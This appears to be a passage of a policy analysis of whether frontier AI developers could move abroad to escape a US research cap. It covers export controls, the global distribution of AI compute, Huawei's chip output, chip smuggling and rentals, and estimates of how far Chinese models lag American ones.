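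Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one as broad as this. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours. A company that announced a move abroad could expect the US government to act about as quickly.

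The legal basis was much weaker than the result suggests. The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet its restrictions applied to foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order went beyond the law.

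These doubts apply less to a real relocation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so it is a stretch to call this a release of technology. Shipping chips or copying weights to a foreign server is much closer to ordinary exporting.

The order also gave some people a reason to leave. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein warns that if weights were controlled, developers could lose access to foreign researchers they need, including some who could fix the problem that worried the government. If the government used them often enough, controls meant to keep AI in the country could encourage foreign staff to work elsewhere.

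### Possible ways round the controls

One objection to Redwood's argument is that current export law doesn't specifically restrict model weights. The Biden administration created a control category for them in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer might therefore copy its weights to a foreign data centre before anyone forbade it.

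Commerce could respond with another letter, and Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export law better than any other item does. Whether IEEPA would apply is less certain, because Congress has exempted "informational materials" from it, and a court might decide that a model or its outputs qualify. The objection is therefore correct about the law as it stands, and a developer that already had copies abroad would be harder to stop, though it would still be short of chips.

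A developer could instead move its headquarters to another country and keep renting compute in the United States. This avoids the chip problem but leaves the company dependent on the government it wanted to escape. An American limit on research could apply to any data centre on American soil, whoever rents it. Washington might also cut the company off as a foreign customer, which Leicht thinks it could do quite easily. Because it is disputed whether remote access is an export, Commerce might need a new law or a different power, such as IEEPA, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services for Russia.

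A developer that became foreign by moving its headquarters would also lose an exemption from some chip licensing. Under the November rule, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licenses for chips in the five added countries, as long as the required reports are filed.

A frontier developer that moved to China would face much stricter limits on chips. Anyone supplying chips to an overseas data centre, even one outside China, needs a license if they know it will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far too few for frontier training.

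Work could also move abroad gradually. An American developer might put each new data centre in a friendly country, hire more of its researchers there, and never announce a move. Leicht recommends that American allies encourage a version of this by offering cheap energy, quick permits, government contracts and looser copyright rules, so that a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business ends up on their territory. The aim is to protect both the developers and the allies from erratic decisions in Washington. Leicht advises against public offers to poach a company, since Anthropic would have to reject them loudly to avoid further punishment.

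A developer would most plausibly leave gradually, because each step would look like ordinary business. Biden's rule would have required companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but no such requirement is in force now. The exemption in the November rule even gives American companies an advantage over foreign ones when they build in the five added countries. Redwood still expects a gradual departure to provoke the government, and notes that the company would continue to need American banks and cloud providers.

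Moving work abroad gradually would not quickly free a developer from regulation. As long as it remains an American company, Congress can regulate its work abroad, and export rules still apply to its chips when someone resells them or changes how they are used. Real independence would take years of building, and the developer would need new chips throughout. A pause of a few months would end long before then, but a permanent cap on research would give companies much more time and reason to prepare an exit.

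### Rules that apply wherever the developer is

A developer gains little by leaving a country whose rules apply to everyone who sells there. The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers some foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. A European developer that moved to the United States would still have to comply with the Act if it wanted to sell to Europeans, just as OpenAI, an American company, has to.

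This explains why Altman threatened to stop operating in Europe rather than to move. A foreign developer can avoid the Act only by giving up the European market, which costs it sales and removes very little of its research from European control. The same would be true of an American law requiring safety tests for every model sold in the United States.

Market rules work less well against dangerous research. The AI Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer can use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. To cap research compute, a government therefore needs control over the company or its data centres. It could try to extend the cap abroad by refusing entry to any model whose developer had exceeded it there. The EU similarly expects developers that sell there to respect its copyright rules on training data, wherever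 the training took place. But inspectors enforcing a compute cap would have to find out how much compute a foreign company had used, perhaps without access to its buildings, and the company might decide that the lead it gained was worth losing the market.

### What happened when America restricted stem-cell funding

Economists have also measured the effect of a restriction on scientific research in a field where the United States was a leader. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any cell in the body. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, this was the first time the government had agreed to fund such research, but the money could go only to work on 21 cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private money to study newer lines, so the policy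 was not a ban, though people often call it one.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used publication and citation records to measure the policy's effect. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that the policy did not affect. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the policy. Comparing American research before and after 2001 would not have been enough, because the field was new and growing everywhere.

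The number of American papers on these cells fell 35 to 40% below what the trend implied. ITIF (2012), a technology policy think tank, cited this as evidence that even modest changes in science policy can matter. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the gap then narrowed. Researchers at elite American institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners drove the recovery.

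The 35 to 40% figure measures how much less research Americans did than expected, which corresponds to R, the development prevented at home. It does not measure how much extra work foreigners did as a result, so it gives no leakage rate. Some of the missing research may never have been done anywhere, so the figure does not mean that this share of the research moved abroad.

The comparison with AI is loose in two other ways, both of which suggest that AI developers would find it harder to work around a limit. Bush restricted only federal funding, so stem-cell scientists could carry on with a private grant or a partner in another country, while a cap on AI research would restrict the work itself, whoever paid for it. A frontier developer looking for a partner abroad would also need one with an enormous data centre, and the US government has more power over chips than it had over cell cultures.

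But the stem-cell researchers adapted without emigrating in large numbers. The best-funded institutions found other money, and individual scientists found collaborators abroad, mostly within a few years. The richest AI companies might respond similarly, moving selected projects to foreign partners and overseas data centres while keeping their headquarters in California. A government that watched only for companies leaving would miss these transfers.

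## Where frontier AI is developed, and what keeps it there

A developer can move projects abroad only if another country has the chips, money and skilled people to take them on. Few countries do, though the number depends on whether one looks at compute, models, researchers or money.

### Compute

Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips (joining each processor to its memory), so customs records show where the chips go next. Epoch AI combined such records with estimates of China's own production and found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so was in other countries.

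The American share is growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China had about 18% of the chips by number, but many were weaker models, so its average chip had little more than half the computing power of the average chip worldwide.

Customs records can miss smuggled chips, and outsiders know little about Chinese data centres. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's capacity and China had 15%, according to an older Epoch AI count of known computer clusters. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. China's exact share is uncertain, but by both methods the United States has at least five times as much capacity.

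A chip's location does not show who controls it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the countries where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters from the countries where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but Switzerland hosts only one on its territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Hosting a company's headquarters or its production does not by itself give a government control.

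Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre through a Singaporean subsidiary, which rented them from the British company Nscale. A count by location would assign the chips to Norway and a count by owner would assign them to Britain, though a Chinese company uses them.

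Most frontier developers rent their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so ownership data say little about who does the research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) offers rougher estimates of use:

| | AI compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| World, chips sold | About 20 million |
| World, chips in operation | 12–16 million |
| Google, owned | About 5 million |
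| Meta, owned | 2.3 million |
| All of China | About 2 million |
| OpenAI, used | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic, used | 1 million or more |
| xAI, used | 600,000–700,000 |

The rows overlap because Anthropic rents some of its chips from Google. The Chinese figure is three times Epoch's median smuggling estimate of 660,000. OpenAI alone had nearly as much compute as all of China, where dozens of developers share the total.

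The five American developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest ran smaller models or recommendation systems such as Instagram's. A rule that bound only the frontier developers would therefore leave more than half of the chips uncovered, and a company outside the rule could try to rent them. A rule that covered every data centre in the United States would leave considerably fewer chips uncovered.

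### Models, researchers and money

Measuring by models gives China a larger share. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* totals, by country, the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. The United States and China account for nearly all of it. China's developers include Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Mistral, in France, is probably the best-known developer outside those two countries.

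This measure depends on what developers disclose, and they have disclosed little about closed frontier models since early 2025. It also doesn't show how much one country's models depend on another country's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western hardware.

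Researchers have spread out more than chips have. MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied China's economy, compared leading researchers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. The share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. These figures are old, and conference authors don't represent the people who run the largest training jobs well, since many of those people no longer publish. But the figures suggest that China has plenty of people who could do frontier research if they had the chips.

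After compute, the gap between American and Chinese AI companies is widest in money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, since anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, but it is a better guide to what the companies can afford. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings, and have since raised those plans. On average, each company's original plan was about nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

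Frontier models come from two countries, the United States and China, but compute and revenue are concentrated mostly in the United States. Chinese developers are therefore capable enough to take the place of American ones, even with a tenth of the compute. American developers would have a harder time finding somewhere to relocate. They could hardly move to China, which has the second-largest stock of chips, and every other country starts with a share of the remaining 18%.

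### The chip supply chain

American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors with lithography machines, which use light to project the circuit pattern onto silicon discs called wafers. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the advanced lithography machines.

A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung are major suppliers. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks TSMC's most advanced wafers, its packaging and HBM supply as the critical components. A shortage of any one of them delays the finished chip.

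China has companies at most of these stages, but American and allied export controls keep them from buying the best equipment. One effect is a lower yield, the fraction of chips that work. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. At a 50% yield, a factory needs nearly twice the wafers and machine time that it would at 90% to make the same number of working chips.

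The United States does not control this chain alone. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, but new American factories still depend on Asian suppliers, as Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* explains. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy comes from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Still, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

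American dominance in compute therefore depends on the cooperation of Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies and their governments. A country that wanted to host a departing American developer would need the same cooperation, probably against the US government's wishes.

### Capital, a market for compute, and staff

A one-gigawatt campus planned in France is supposed to hold about 500,000 AI chips. At $40,000 each, Epoch AI's rough price for Nvidia's B300, the chips would cost $20 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. A country would have to keep buying chips to keep up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a data centre that was among the world's largest when it opened can look ordinary two years later.

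Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, equivalent to about 3% of American GDP. Cloud companies pay for much of it, and now spend most of the profits from their other businesses on it. Developers add what they can earn and raise. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which let it rent far more compute. Better-funded developers train better models and earn more from them, so the money tends to stay where it already is. This could reverse if investors lost patience, since American developers depend on outside money more than a state-backed programme would.

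The United States also has something like a local market for huge blocks of compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. A developer in France or the Emirates that suddenly needed that much compute would have nobody nearby to rent it from.

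Researchers tend to go where the chips are. *America and China*, Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency, argues that American developers use their revenue to attract engineers from around the world. Many are Chinese, drawn by higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. A researcher who leaves the United States on their own gives up the compute and the colleagues, even if a new employer matches the salary. The country would attract fewer researchers if it made foreign staff unwelcome, as its June order against Anthropic briefly did.

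### Why Huawei is unlikely to close the gap by 2030

China's best hope of escaping the chip controls is to make its own chips, and Huawei is its leading designer. According to Epoch AI, by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of AI compute in China. The main reason was that official Nvidia exports had stopped.

Epoch AI's report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* compares the two companies' output by multiplying the number of chips each makes by the processing power of each chip. For 2026, it forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore have less than 4% of the total processing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of the four-year-old H100.

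Memory is the tightest limit. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower ordinary memory, which limits their uses, and the remaining 510,000 will need foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile exceeded 10 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

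Epoch's main forecast for 2028 counts only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In that forecast, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, slightly more than it makes now. Nvidia's output grows about fourfold, to nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output falls relative to Nvidia's, to roughly 1%.

The forecast rests on several assumptions:

- CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, raises the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028.
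- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, with the rest going to other Chinese chip designers.
- Nvidia keeps buying around half of the world's HBM.
- SMIC stays roughly one generation of technology behind where it would be with the best lithography machines, while TSMC keeps improving.

Nvidia would keep a large lead over Huawei even if some of these estimates were far off. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei in 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it, which would cost over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

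Other forecasts put Huawei's output at a similar scale. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) deliberately assumed very high Huawei production and still estimated that the company would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the think tank Institute for Progress that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. These forecasts probably share many of the same inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

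Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba, as well as Google's chips on the American side. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, and Huawei does better on other measures. Its share in 2028 would be about 3% if counted by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work. Huawei also links thousands of chips into single systems to make up for each chip's weakness. But its software wastes more of the hardware's computing power. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese developers who have no alternative may gradually find and fix these problems. For now,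 Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Chinese developers can also get American chips. Epoch's estimate of smuggled compute ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the rest of China's compute stayed at about 1.3 million, the country would have 8% of the world total at the low end of that range and nearly 15% at the high end.

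Part of the evidence for chip smuggling to China comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, takes the gap as a sign of smuggling, though it cannot show what the shipments contained.

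Other estimates use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At the ratio of power to compute in OpenAI's data centres, that would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, towards the top of Epoch's range, but the total may include chips that arrived in 2026.

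None of this counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI leaves these out of its smuggling estimate because American rules generally allowed such rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, and that in August a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented the chips.

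Renting then became harder. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on partners that rent out its chips overseas, and the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips rose to $2.8 million. The November export rule added the licensing limits described earlier. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week, Asian data centres were looking for American customers and B300 rental prices were falling. Chips in Asia that might have served Chinese developers were now on offer to American ones. At least in the short run, the rule further concentrated the use of compute, even though the chips stayed in Asia.

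The United States decided to allow licensed sales of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded that the decision would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for Chinese customers by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing to approve imports.

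By late November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 computes at the same speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Beijing presumably wants to protect demand for Chinese chips. Its import limits left China with a smaller share of compute in late 2026 than it would have had under Washington's rules alone.

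### Data centres in the Gulf, Europe and Asia

Several other countries plan campuses large enough for frontier training. These are the largest non-American plans in Epoch AI's data, most of them announced in the first half of 2025:

| Campus | Planned power (gigawatts) | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 | 2030 |
| South Korea, south-west | 3 | 2028 |
| DataVolt, Neom, Saudi Arabia | 1.5 | 2031 |
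| FluidStack, France | 1 | 2028 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar, India | 1 | 2027 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 0.5 | 2030 |

Together, the six campuses would provide 12 gigawatts. OpenAI internally forecasts that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, so a single American developer expects to use about as much as all six would provide years later. Many of the campuses' dates are guesses, and some of the projects may never happen. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which the war in Iran made a real prospect, could also slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

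The largest of these projects would do little to spread control. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus, but American companies will help operate it, and OpenAI is the intended user of a one-gigawatt section. If it opens on schedule, the Emirates' share of the world's compute will rise sharply, but the developers will still be American. The French campus, by contrast, is intended for Mistral. It could give Europe a developer with far more compute than it has now, though still less than the American leaders will have by then.

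Spreading data centres among allies may even be the aim. Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If democracies are counted as a group, a data centre in France counts for the same side as one in Texas. But a government trying to enforce a research cap can inspect only the data centre on its own soil.

American hardware abroad can also help Chinese developers without smuggling. Data centres full of American chips run Chinese models for their customers, and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that this helps those models spread. This hosting brings Chinese developers users and perhaps revenue, but it doesn't give them the chips to train their next models.

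### What could change by 2030

Today's distribution of chips does not determine the future one. If sales of new compute grow by a factor of g each year, the last n years account for 1 − 1/gⁿ of all compute ever sold. At the recent growth rate of 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the last two years make up 84% of the total. By the end of 2030, most of the world's AI compute will come from chips that have not been made yet.

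Suppose the United States keeps getting 78% of new compute until the end of 2028 and then, because export rules or investors' moods change, gets only 60% for the next two years. Its share of total compute would fall to about 63% by the end of 2030. If growth in total compute slowed to 1.5 times a year, its share would fall only to about 68%, because older chips would make up more of the stock. This is only an illustration, but it shows that concentration depends on who can keep buying new chips.

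For China, the forecasts depend mostly on policy. With tight controls and only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Large sales of American chips would raise China's share much faster than Huawei could, if Beijing let them in and Chinese companies could pay for them. According to Nanos and colleagues, Congress was moving towards tighter rules in December 2026, and more export-control bills were coming. A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut the supply of new chips to nearly everyone. The United States would then rely on its existing stock, which is by far the largest.

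A few companies could use a larger share of the world's AI compute even if compute spreads to more countries. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% within five years, by Epoch's simple calculation. Once the two companies used most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as total production, and fourfold annual growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

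If those two companies took most of the world's compute, American law would reach most frontier research, even research run on chips in Abu Dhabi or Malaysia. The relocation objection would then depend on what those two companies did, but the claim that a rival will build the technology anyway would still depend on China. China can remain one of only two countries with near-frontier models as long as following the leader takes much less compute than leading.

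## How quickly followers reach the leader's level

Chinese developers have roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet their best models trail the American ones by only months. Estimates of the lag in 2026 run from a few weeks to nine months. If American developers paused, a rival would reach the same capability almost immediately at the low end of that range and after most of a year at the high end. The estimates differ mainly because testers choose different tasks and convert scores into months in different ways.

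### How Epoch AI measures the lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and no single benchmark can compare models from different years. The benchmarks of 2023 are too easy for current models, and current ones would have defeated the models of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by combining the results of many benchmarks on one scale. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has a capability c. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

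1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Software then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model doesn't have to take every test, and hard tests count more than easy ones when comparing two strong models.

Epoch AI measures the lag in months by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.5, so the lag was five months. Counting from GPT-5, an August 2025 model that K2.6 beat, would have given a lag of eight months. After a Chinese model's release, the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears.

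By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

### Why a gap of 2.7% can be many months

Percentages make the gap look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. That figure comes from a leaderboard where users pick the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site turns their votes into chess-style ratings. For a leader rated 1,500, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Both models can answer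 many everyday questions well, so votes on those questions show little about which model could do a week of research.

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scores about 158, a difference of 5%, although OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, the same difference would be 14%. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The trend may be real, but converting 3% into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

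The lag in months is roughly the gap in ECI points divided by the number of points the leader gains each month. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the American frontier rose by about 0.8 points a month, so an eight-point gap meant a lag of nearly ten months. By July 2026, scaling01 found that Anthropic's scores were rising by about 1.5 points a month, even excluding its strongest model. At that rate, an eight-point gap means a lag of a little over five months. The lag can therefore shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the follower is no closer in ability.

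### The government's estimate, and objections to it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, close to GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek reported results level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI also used item response theory, in a simpler form without slopes. It gave DeepSeek's model 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time is one that GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time. The scores on individual benchmarks were much less uniform:

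| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 96–97% |

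Nearly all of the gap comes from the first three rows. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so those three of the nine benchmarks carry half the total weight. CAISI has not published PortBench, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair. It also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls and has some interest in finding that China is well behind.

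However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. The maths contests could hardly have shown a gap, since both models get nearly everything right. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis without government involvement, found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks. It estimated that open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4–6 months behind on the public ones.

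A worse problem with public benchmarks is that developers can train for them. They can train a model on similar tasks, or the answers can accidentally end up in the training data. Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for its Kimi K3 model in July, and scaling01 points out that 24 of them tested vision or agent tasks, while none tested hacking, biology or long documents. Private tests are probably a better guide to general ability, although CAISI's figure of eight months depends heavily on three benchmarks, only two of which are private.

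### Estimates after Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 made the disagreement much wider. On Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose models it discussed.

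On the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scaling01 found K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six based on the two countries' trend lines. The lag also varied widely by subject. K3 was at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips, but it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in advanced mathematics.

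Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the overall lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". Dan Wang, in a November essay in Freedom Frequency, still put American developers' lead at six to nine months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on October 23. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores, and found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. So the newest Chinese model may have cut the lag to about three months, at least on the tests used in that comparison.

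All these estimates compare released models. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could add a month to the true gap. For a government worried about what a developer builds without releasing it, the gap between internal models is the one that matters, and outsiders can't measure it.

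### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The gap between closed and open-weight models is a separate measurement, though people often use one for the other. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and eight ECI points behind the best closed one. Epoch's test was lenient, since it recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. When the open model had to score higher outright, the lag was six months.

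Epoch earlier estimated that open models were three months behind on average from 2023 to October 2025, while Chinese models were seven months behind over nearly the same period. The gap for open models was smaller partly because American companies, especially Meta, made some of the best ones in those years. Now nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two gaps are similar. The gaps could diverge again. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba has been leaning towards closed releases, and American companies still publish open models, such as Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind.

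Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran 70 narrow hacking tests. It estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, as Import AI (2026) reported. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack.

### How followers catch up

Followers can do their own research, and Chinese developers do a lot of it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and calls Moonshot's work on agent swarms homegrown. But Epoch doubts that companies with a tenth of the compute can innovate more than the leaders, because most research compute goes to experiments and some new methods work best at large scale.

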